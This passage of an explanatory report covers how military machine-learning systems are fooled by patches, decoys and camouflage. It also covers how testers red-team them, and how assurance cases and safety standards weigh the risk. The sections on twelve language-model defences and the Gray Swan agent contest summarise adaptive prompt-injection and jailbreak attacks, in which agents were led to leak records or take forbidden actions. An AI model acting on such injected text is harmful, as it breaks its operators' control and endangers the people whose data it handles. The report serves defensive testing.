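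An enemy may also attack a model through the computer system it runs on, by targeting the stored model, the data, the software or the hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that, for an attacker who already has network access, this is often more practical than designing deceptive inputs. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on ML.

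### The case that laboratory results overstate the danger

Fooling a model with a digital file is much easier than fooling a camera several kilometres away. The Dakota Digital Academy describes a sweater whose swirling pattern makes object-recognition software overlook the wearer. The sweater works in a controlled setting but generally fails against real surveillance. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

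In their own study, Zhang, Lohn and their colleagues imagined an enemy hiding a valuable object from cameras, imaging radar and receivers that intercept communications. Software searched the data and combined the results, and people checked only the detections. The researchers assumed that the enemy could not get into the network and so had to change the object, its surroundings or the signal.

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches designed to confuse three detection models, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of all three. When they added the patches digitally to the models' own pictures, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimated that at realistic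 surveillance distances, a patch might have to be as large as a football field.

They also argued that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden for long. If a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame, but successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next.

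Zhang and colleagues simulated adding a one-foot metal reflector to vehicles in radar images. The detection model's score, which measures how well it finds and identifies vehicles on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained the model on such images, the score recovered to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could draw an analyst's attention to what the enemy wanted to hide. Larger reflectors might hide a whole area, but the researchers did not test any.

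With intercepted speech, crude methods worked better than a sophisticated attack. A program correctly identified Mandarin speakers 82 per cent of the time on average. The sophisticated attack, which adds static too faint to hear, reduced this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate to 32 per cent. Even a one-tenth cut in the sampling rate seriously reduced accuracy without an audible difference.

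That comparison was not quite fair, because the sophisticated attack was designed for software that transcribes speech. It made such software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", and it could succeed every time. But it required full knowledge of the model, and it failed when Zhang and colleagues sent the recording by radio.

They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. Using several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, since a painted pattern doesn't affect radar. But they warned against relying on a simple majority vote among sensors. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three kinds of sensor had failed to identify her correctly, so a vote would have failed too.

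The physical argument is strong for a surveillance aircraft far from its target. It is weaker for a cheap attack drone that flies up to a truck, because the patches on the Jeep confused the models at close range. Zhang and colleagues were more worried about speech, where newer attacks needed less knowledge of the model. One attack published in 2021 worked over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of laboratory trials. They also left out attacks through the network, which *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* considers more practical once an enemy has access.

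### Cheap deception also counts

If netting or static works better than a mathematically designed pattern, a sensible enemy will use netting or static. This is a reason to expect few sophisticated attacks, but it doesn't make the system more reliable, because a commander who loses track of a launcher has the same problem whichever method the enemy used.

Zhang and colleagues studied only how to hide objects and left decoys for later work, so their results are little help in estimating how many plywood launchers it would take to overwhelm the analysts. They did note that each decoy the defender identifies becomes a training example, which is a drawback for the enemy.

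The best objection is that camouflage and decoys fooled people long before anyone used ML. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about radar, where an enemy could transmit false signals that deceive both the software and the analyst. The planner should therefore count only the extra risk, by asking whether a trick fools the system more often than it would fool the people whose work it does, as is sometimes plainly the case.

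### Evidence from exercises and war

In the best-known exercise, a squad of US Marines walked around for six days in front of a robot from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to provide data for training it to detect people approaching. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Paul Scharre describes the exercise in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats his account.

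The account comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and describes one trial of an experimental system whose training data showed little except people walking. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The trial does show that attackers may not need to know anything about ML. A person would have been unlikely to miss the box, especially as Root said he could hear the Marines giggling inside it.

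Russia has put tyres on its bombers in a real war, but the evidence that they work is weaker. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats Schuyler Moore's remarks as confirmation that this was Russia's purpose. In the remarks it quotes, however, she mentioned the tyres only as an unclassified example, gave no figures and did not say that a missile had missed. These seekers compare sensor images with stored ones, which need not involve ML.

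In late May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks painted with bold white stripes or swirls appeared on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, thought the paint was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones searching for targets, but said its effect was not yet known. The pattern might do little against infrared cameras, and it makes the trucks more conspicuous to people. Ukraine could also train drones to look for the stripes. A researcher quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the paint's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether it also reduced the truck's heat signature.

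Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL in *Zebra Trucks* that the paint might work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer resemble the pictures developers used to train the software. A person would easily see through the disguise. His laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, repeated the argument in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), so the two sources count as one opinion. The photographs and expert comments make it likely that Russian units consider the paint worth trying, but they do not show how many drones it has fooled.

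Even if the stripes work, their value depends on how quickly Ukraine can respond. Humphreys expected developers to need thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern. Moore described the same problem with the tyres, saying that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Zhang and colleagues were more optimistic, estimating that a countermeasure would take days to weeks to develop and hours to install. But they thought the time needed to notice an attack varied widely and depended partly on luck.

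Evidence from the Middle East is poorer still. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States relied on the AI-powered Maven Smart System to help choose targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Enemies there therefore had an obvious reason to try deception. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026) found that a widely shared picture of a US strike on aircraft painted on an Iranian airfield was fake. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found no evidence that Iran had confirmed using the tactic. No official has confirmed social-media users' claim that a helicopter in an Israeli strike video from 4 March was a decoy. Even a confirmed strike on a decoy would not show that software, rather than a person, had mistaken it for a real target.

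### Why a successful attack may stay hidden

If software marks a decoy as a launcher, an analyst can find the mistake by looking at the picture, but a real launcher that the software misses has no mark to check. In the arrangement Zhang and colleagues imagined, people reviewed only the detections, so nobody would have looked at the footage where the attack had worked.

Analysts usually cannot check everything else. US officers told the Wall Street Journal that analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence typically collected, as The Decoder reported in 2026. If analysts chose that 4 per cent at random and always recognised a launcher when they saw one, they would have a 4 per cent chance of catching a single miss. If the enemy used the same disguise 50 times, the chance of catching it at least once would rise to about 87 per cent. An enemy who saves a disguise for one decisive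 day is therefore much less likely to have it discovered beforehand.

An attacker also has reason to keep quiet about a method he wants to use again, and the victim doesn't want to tell him that it worked. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but would not discuss specifics. Moore called her example unclassified, which suggests there may be classified ones. A planner can therefore learn little from the small number of public cases about how often such attacks succeed.

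### How capable AI changes the attacker's costs

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues expected the expense of an attack to deter an enemy. Much of that expense was for skilled office work, such as gathering and labeling pictures, training a substitute model, reading the research and getting published attacks to run. AI agents can now do much of this work. The program that beat KataGo was an early example of an automated search for weaknesses.

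Automation can also improve crude deception. An enemy could generate pictures of a truck in thousands of paint schemes, run them through every open detection model he can download, and use only the schemes that fool most of the models. He still would not know whether the best scheme would fool the real system, but his guess would be much better than that of a soldier choosing a pattern by eye.

Greater skill helps an adversary less with carrying out an attack in the field than with designing it. Even a well-designed pattern fails if the camera can't make it out, and somebody still has to paint it on the truck. Tests of how well AI systems break into computer networks are relevant to the theft of a model or tampering with its data, but they don't show whether a painted pattern will hide a truck from the model.

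The planner can ask testers to attempt the same attack on a particular system with and without a current AI agent, and to record the hours, money and number of attempts in each case. The adversary description should include the agent's name and the date of the figures, because a newer agent could make the figures obsolete within months.

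## Testing a system against an attacker who adapts

Once the planner has described the adversary, testers can play that part. They need to study the system's defences and look for ways around them, as a real enemy would. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. A test without such attacks can make a system seem more secure than it is.

### Why average accuracy says little about chosen inputs

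Developers usually report a model's accuracy on a large set of test pictures. Suppose the model that looks for missile launchers is right on 99 per cent of 10,000 pictures from ordinary drone flights. That figure is a good estimate of how it will do on similar flights, as long as nobody is trying to fool it.

Now suppose that one pattern of netting makes the model miss a launcher every time. The weakness has no effect on the score if none of the 10,000 pictures shows the netting, and lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point if ten of them do. But an enemy who discovers the pattern will put it over all his launchers, and the model will find none of them. More pictures from ordinary flights would not reveal this, just as KataGo's many ordinary games did not reveal its weakness.

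### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What testers do | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Run the model alone on pictures the developers have not seen, and attack it using a full copy | How accurate the model is, and some of the ways it fails | Whether a failure would matter to the mission |
| Whole-system test | Run the model with its real sensors, software and network links | Whether other parts catch the model's mistakes or make them worse | What an inventive enemy would try |
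| Red-teaming | Attack the whole system with knowledge of its defences | That certain attacks work, and what they cost | That no attack works |
| Operational trial | Have the intended users do realistic work while others play the enemy | Whether the unit can still do its job | How often rare failures happen |

Each component test takes few resources, so testers can run thousands of them. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of many AI-enabled systems, requires an independent set of test data that shares nothing with the training data. Testers must keep this set from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test, even unintentionally. The set should also include conditions missing from the training data.

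A model may behave differently once engineers install it. They often compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, for example, and the manual requires evaluators to consider how compression affects the model's performance.

Red-teaming means testing a system with people or programs that play the adversary. In the first round, the red team should know how the defences work, even if the planner doubts that the enemy does, because designs leak and the enemy can recover crashed drones. A second round, in which the red team knows only what the enemy probably knows, would then show how much protection secrecy adds. If an attack works only in the first round, the planner knows to guard the information withheld in the second.

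Operational trials include the people who will use the system. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, warned that technical measurements of a system or its parts may not match its performance in operations. Under the manual, testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. For cyber tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) adds maintainers, network administrators and help desk staff, any of whom an attacker might deceive.

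A trial of the launcher system could give two groups of analysts the same six hours of footage, with the same decoys and netting, and let only one group use the system. If that group finds fewer launchers, perhaps because its analysts stop looking at unmarked footage, the system is doing harm even if the model has passed every earlier test. The comparison also measures the risk that the software adds. But trials are expensive, so they may total only a few days, which is too little time to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand flights. Testers can use those days better by bringing only the disguises that worked best in earlier stages.

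### What a test report must state

Testers often sum up their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve what the attacker intended. A rate of 4 per cent means little unless the reader knows what access the attackers had. It is reassuring if they had a full copy of the model, but much less so if they could only watch drones fly over.

The report should also state how many people, hours and how much computing and money the testers used, since a team that stopped after an afternoon may have found only the obvious attacks. It should state how many attempts they made and whether they could see the result of each one before making the next.

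The choice of success criterion can change the measured success rate. Hiding a launcher in one frame of video is much easier than keeping it off the map for six hours, so the same netting might succeed 90 per cent of the time by the first criterion and never by the second. The report must also identify the version of the whole system, including the model, the software around it, the sensors and any standing instructions to a language model.

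### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If an attacker fails in all 300 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attacker's success rate is about 1 per cent per attempt. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so 30 attempts give a bound of about 10 per cent and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. One success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

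An attacker who succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent or less requires a success rate of no more than about 0.05 per cent per attempt, and it would take some 6,000 trials without a successful attack to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Testers can run that many trials on a language model by sending it messages, but that many would be impractical if each one meant hiding a launcher under netting.

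The bound holds only if the test attacks are a fair sample of what the enemy will do, and the enemy has good reason to use attacks that weren't tested. For example, three hundred failed attacks with painted patterns put no bound on how well smoke would work.

It also holds only if the attempts are independent. If testers used ten disguises 30 times each, they may have learned about only ten disguises. Counting ten trials instead of 300 raises the upper bound from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. The enemy's attempts may not be independent either. The figure of 18 per cent is too low if he learns from each failure, because his twentieth attempt is then more likely to succeed than his first, and too high if he keeps repeating a trick that the system always catches.

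### Twelve defences against better attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the choice of attack matters by retesting 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but researchers in this field typically test with a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search that isn't adapted to the defence.

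Nasr and colleagues instead worked in rounds. They produced candidate attacks, scored each one, and used the best as the starting point for the next round. One version used the model's internal calculations to guide the search, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model vary the most promising texts. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to beat it.

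| How the defence works | Defences | Results of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success against the first two, 98% against RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% success |
| Uses a separate filter to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% success against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
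| Relies on a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's substituted task with Data Sentinel; 95% success against MELON |

With a fixed list of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A planner who saw only those figures might have given the model access to sensitive files. Inside knowledge also helped the attacker against MELON, where the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without it and 95 per cent with full knowledge of the defence.

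On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people were competing against one program, but the result still suggests that an automated test alone would have missed attacks that people could find. Nasr and colleagues want companies to keep using human red teams and to tell those teams about every defence in the system.

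These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They may also overstate what an enemy could do in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and against filters their search used the filter's confidence in each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, but a planner also needs to know how hard that would be. They found filters useful for stopping crude attacks, so filters may be worth having against a militia.

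Nasr and colleagues also warn against letting a program decide which attacks succeeded, because an attack may have fooled that program instead of the system being tested. They checked their own successes by hand. In their view, a tester can report at most that a serious attempt to break a defence failed.

### Public contests against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The contestants did not know which model they faced, but they saw the results quickly and could try again. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges ruled first on each attack,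 and contestants could appeal to human experts.

More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4 per cent. Gray Swan and the institute also calculated the success rate per user session, which was 12.7 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistook the second for a rate per attempt would overestimate how often attempts succeeded by a factor of almost four.

Direct attacks, in which the contestant typed to the agent, succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, compared with 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, in which the contestant hid text in material the agent would read. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the indirect rate was 36.8 per cent. These rates are a problem for an intelligence cell that wants an agent to read captured documents, because an adversary could have hidden text in them.

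The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per goal, the attacks achieved 20 to 60 per cent of the goals, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attempts, they achieved nearly all the goals on most models, including two that were not in the contest. The single-attempt rates would be lower for attacks chosen at random, because these had all worked before, but an enemy would also keep a list of attacks that work.

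Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to beat the others too. Models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses, so an army that uses one model to check another should probably buy them from different companies. More capable models were not consistently harder to fool, so a planner can't assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

The tools were simulated and the models are now old, so the rates are poor estimates for a current system. Anthropic's figure of about 1 per cent, from later in 2025, came from a different test, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is real progress.

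Gray Swan has since made such contests a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a competition on indirect prompt injection, with rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. British and US government institutes are partners. Contestants try to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money, while the agent works on tasks as hard as current models can manage. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on the agent software that companies use.

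Repeated rounds of a contest suit technology that changes every few months, because contestants can attack the new models with new ideas. A defence ministry can test on the same schedule, though with fewer attackers if the system is classified.

### How the US armed forces test

DARPA's programme GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, funded defences against deceptive inputs and tools for testing them. Its successor, SABER, is meant to create a model red team that can attack ground vehicles and aircraft likely to enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested attacks in far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, so the risks to deployed military systems "remain largely unknown".

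DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set out a plan for 24 months of repeated exercises, in which the team would improve its techniques as it went. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the red team will get different amounts of information about the target, to measure how much access matters. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with small photographs, and SABER could show whether the result holds for a moving vehicle. The team also has to deal with several sensors at once, since the vehicle has cameras and laser sensors and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras.

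Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported that the defence company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract under the programme. A planner who has to decide on a system in 2026 probably can't wait for the findings.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual already requires security tests to include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from the model. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon considers test methods for them too immature. So if the launcher system used a language model to read reports, the manual would cover the image model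 but not the language model, which is the part most exposed to prompt injection.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing. Congress created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

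Hegseth argued that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, and CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put the office's annual cost at about $377 million. Delay can be harmful, since soldiers may die for lack of a system that is still in testing. There was also independent evidence that Pentagon testing needed reform. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a December 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that policies for most weapons spending largely lacked practices that help companies deliver faster. But those practices include involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly, which would be hard with far fewer testers.

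Robert Behler, who led the office in Donald Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do all the work the law requires. t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert* quotes two other critics. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former fighter pilot, feared that more systems would turn out less safe or effective than their makers had promised. Mark Cancian, a former Pentagon official, did not expect testing to become ineffective, but he worried that some problems would go unnoticed until combat.

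The evidence so far supports Cancian's version. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had made some processes simpler, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The group that assesses cyber security fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but this is not evidence that any weapon has failed because of the cuts.

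In August 2026, lawmakers also objected, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), that the test office had taken its annual reports off its public website. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, the Pentagon justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble the unclassified details into a map of US weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a good test report where to attack. But without the reports, outsiders can't judge whether a test was any good. An official said the reports had moved to a secure network, so planners with access could still use them.

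The GAO later surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. That is not necessarily a bad sign, because a team that looks for risks is more likely to find them. It is more worrying that three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage.

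### Signs of a weak test

A planner who can't repeat a test can still look for signs that it was weak.

A fixed set of attacks is a weak test, especially if every attack is older than the defence. The developers may have trained the model on those attacks, so a good score could mean only that it remembers them. If the testers stopped after their first attempts failed, they did not test the system against an adaptive attacker.

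Test results can also mislead when developers judge their own systems. Developers are often well placed to find weaknesses because they know the design, and Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to spend time attacking their own defences. But developers also want the system to pass, and they tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Somebody who gains nothing from a pass should choose the final attacks and decide which ones succeeded.

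A test without operators leaves out the people whose judgement the safety argument often relies on. If the developers say an analyst will catch the model's mistakes, the planner should ask how many mistakes real analysts caught when working at their normal pace and without warning of an attack.

The last sign is that a supplier presents last year's results for a model that has since changed. This is easy to miss because the test itself may have been excellent. Retraining, a new sensor or a new data source may have given the enemy a new way in. Repeating the whole programme after every update would be impractical, but testers can rerun the attacks that succeeded or came close last time, then give the red team a few days to attack whatever is new.

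## Building an assurance case from incomplete evidence

By the end of testing, a planner may have component scores, red-team reports and trial results, each with gaps. None is enough by itself to show whether the system is acceptable. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. When the argument concerns only safety, engineers call it a safety case.

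An assurance case starts with a claim, the statement the planner wants to rely on. The evidence is what people have measured, inspected or recorded. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. A score of 99 per cent on a set of test pictures is evidence, but someone still has to explain why that score on those pictures is good enough for the intended job.

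### A case for ranking images

Suppose a reconnaissance unit collects 10,000 images a day and its analysts have time to look at 500. A classifier scores each image by how likely it is to show a missile launcher, and the analysts start with the highest scores. The claim is that the classifier is acceptable for ranking reconnaissance images for human review.

The planner divides this into smaller claims that people can check. The table gives invented results from a trial in which 60 of each day's 10,000 images showed a launcher.

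| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts see more launchers with the ranking than without it | The top 500 images included 45 launchers | The unit's old method finds as many |
| The ranking still helps when an enemy disguises his launchers | With the red team's best netting and decoys, the top 500 included 20 | A disguise that brings the number below 15 |
| Analysts recognise the launchers they see | They identified 43 of the 45 | They begin to skim and miss more |
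| People use the ranking only to decide what to look at first | Written orders, and interviews with everyone who receives the output | A headquarters copies high-scoring images into a target list |

Without the classifier, analysts who picked 500 images at random would see three of the 60 launchers on average. The ranking can therefore be wrong about many images and still be useful, as long as it shows analysts many more launchers than that. An analyst loses a few seconds on each lorry that gets a high score.

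Now suppose headquarters wants to select strike targets directly from the top 500. The classifier and its scores are the same, but 455 of those images show no launcher. If the army struck whatever was in all 500, about nine in ten strikes would hit something other than a launcher.

The trial results are still true, but they no longer support the claim. The first two measure how many launchers reach the top 500, but they don't rule out many other things reaching it too. The analysts' skill is irrelevant if nobody waits for them to look. Developers could mark only the very highest scores. Nearly all of those might be launchers, but that would be a new claim, and the red team would have to test it with decoys built to earn the highest scores.

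### York's method for ML components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), provides standard patterns for assurance arguments and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages that run alongside development, starting with working out what the larger system needs from the ML component and ending with checking the component after installation.

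*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the ML component of a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, and diagrams link the claims to their supporting evidence.

It helps planners to base requirements on the mission. If the unit needs at least 15 launchers in the top 500 when the enemy uses netting, the developers need training pictures that show netting, and the testers need a different set that also shows it. A reviewer can then trace the requirement through each stage and see where evidence is missing.

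According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS applies to offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it. That covers the image classifier but not a filter that keeps learning on a live network. It fits a language model poorly because developers train language models mostly on unlabelled text. AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, so a classifier could meet them all and still leak secret training images. The planner would need a separate claim about confidentiality.

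### Britain's JSP 936

British defence projects must follow the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It lets teams choose their methods but requires their confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it. It covers object-recognition software for surveillance but not ordinary, low-risk office tools.

Several of its rules cover parts of the argument that a team might otherwise skip. The team must define the conditions in which the system has to work and show that it behaves safely outside them. If the test equipment or surroundings differed from those in the field, the team must analyse the differences. As in the Pentagon's manual, the people who verify the model must have their own data.

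When software advises an operator, the team should also identify the operator's other sources of information, to show how much influence the software has. For example, a targeting officer who receives only a map reference from the classifier has no other source, while an analyst who looks at the image does.

JSP 936 also warns of "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process itself will be inadequate. Engineers normally trace each requirement down to the code that meets it. With ML they can often trace a requirement only partway, because no line of code contains the rule for recognising a launcher. The ministry says that in some applications such problems will present too much risk, and AI must not be used. It gives no figure for how much risk is too much, so the planner still has to judge that.

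One permitted argument is that the system adds no more risk than the person or equipment it replaces. This argument suits the ranking case, where nobody would otherwise look at most of the images. It would be harder to make for targeting, where the system would replace a person who examines each target.

The ministry's cover note calls the directive, JSP 936, an "aiming point" in many respects because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply fully should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. A planner who hears that a project follows JSP 936 should ask which mandatory requirements it has not yet met. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a later handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre indicates what evidence the ministry expects in practice.

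### The control categories in MIL-STD-882E

For hardware, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, it adds a method that combines severity with the amount of control the software has, because engineers can rarely work out how likely a single software function is to fail and can't base an estimate on past data.

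Severity has four levels. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cause lost working days or cost at least $100,000, and negligible ones do less harm.

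The software's control has five categories. The table applies them to increasingly limited versions of an armed launcher-hunting system.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no planned way to detect a mistake and intervene in time | Finds a launcher and fires at it |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | Fires after one minute unless an independent safety system stops it |
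| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases several independent safeguards cover each hazard | Proposes a strike, which an officer may order only if radar and a separate map of friendly and civilian positions support it |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to prevent an accident | Ranks images for analysts to examine |
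| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor supplies safety-significant information | Sorts old footage for military historians |

Engineers then look up the category and severity in a matrix. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
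| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test safety in depth. At 2 they can omit the code analysis, and at 3 the design analysis as well. An index of 4 requires only safety testing, and 5 requires no safety work. If a team leaves out the work for an index of 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal request to accept the risk.

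A system that could kill someone moves from category 1 to category 2 if an independent safety system has a minute to stop each shot, but its index stays at 1. The index falls to 2 only when someone else has to complete the command and several independent safeguards cover each hazard. An approval button is not enough, and neither is a second copy of the same model, because the same disguise would fool both copies. The standard also ranks procedures and training last among protective measures and advises against relying on them alone when the harm could be catastrophic or critical.

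A change in how a system is used can change its category, even if the software stays the same. If staff start choosing targets from the image ranking, the ranking supplies safety-critical information and no longer fits category 4. It can then qualify for category 3 only if it has independent safeguards. The vision system in Waltzman and Szayna's tank scenario would not have qualified, because the crews had no independent check on it.

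In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) discuss ML in the US Navy. They think engineers probably can't complete all the required work when an ML function could cause a catastrophe, because they can't analyse a trained model as they would ordinary code. Until new techniques exist, they think the most effective approach is to make the software less important to safety. They recommend asking whether ordinary software could do the job, and whether a person or conventional equipment could check the ML function. If neither is possible, they recommend that the team document the model's weaknesses and say whether an outsider will review the training data.

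This helps but does not solve the problem, because Category 3 still requires a design analysis when someone could die. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what that means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. They developed their advice on a fictional, still unfinished system of delivery robots, so it is an unproven proposal.

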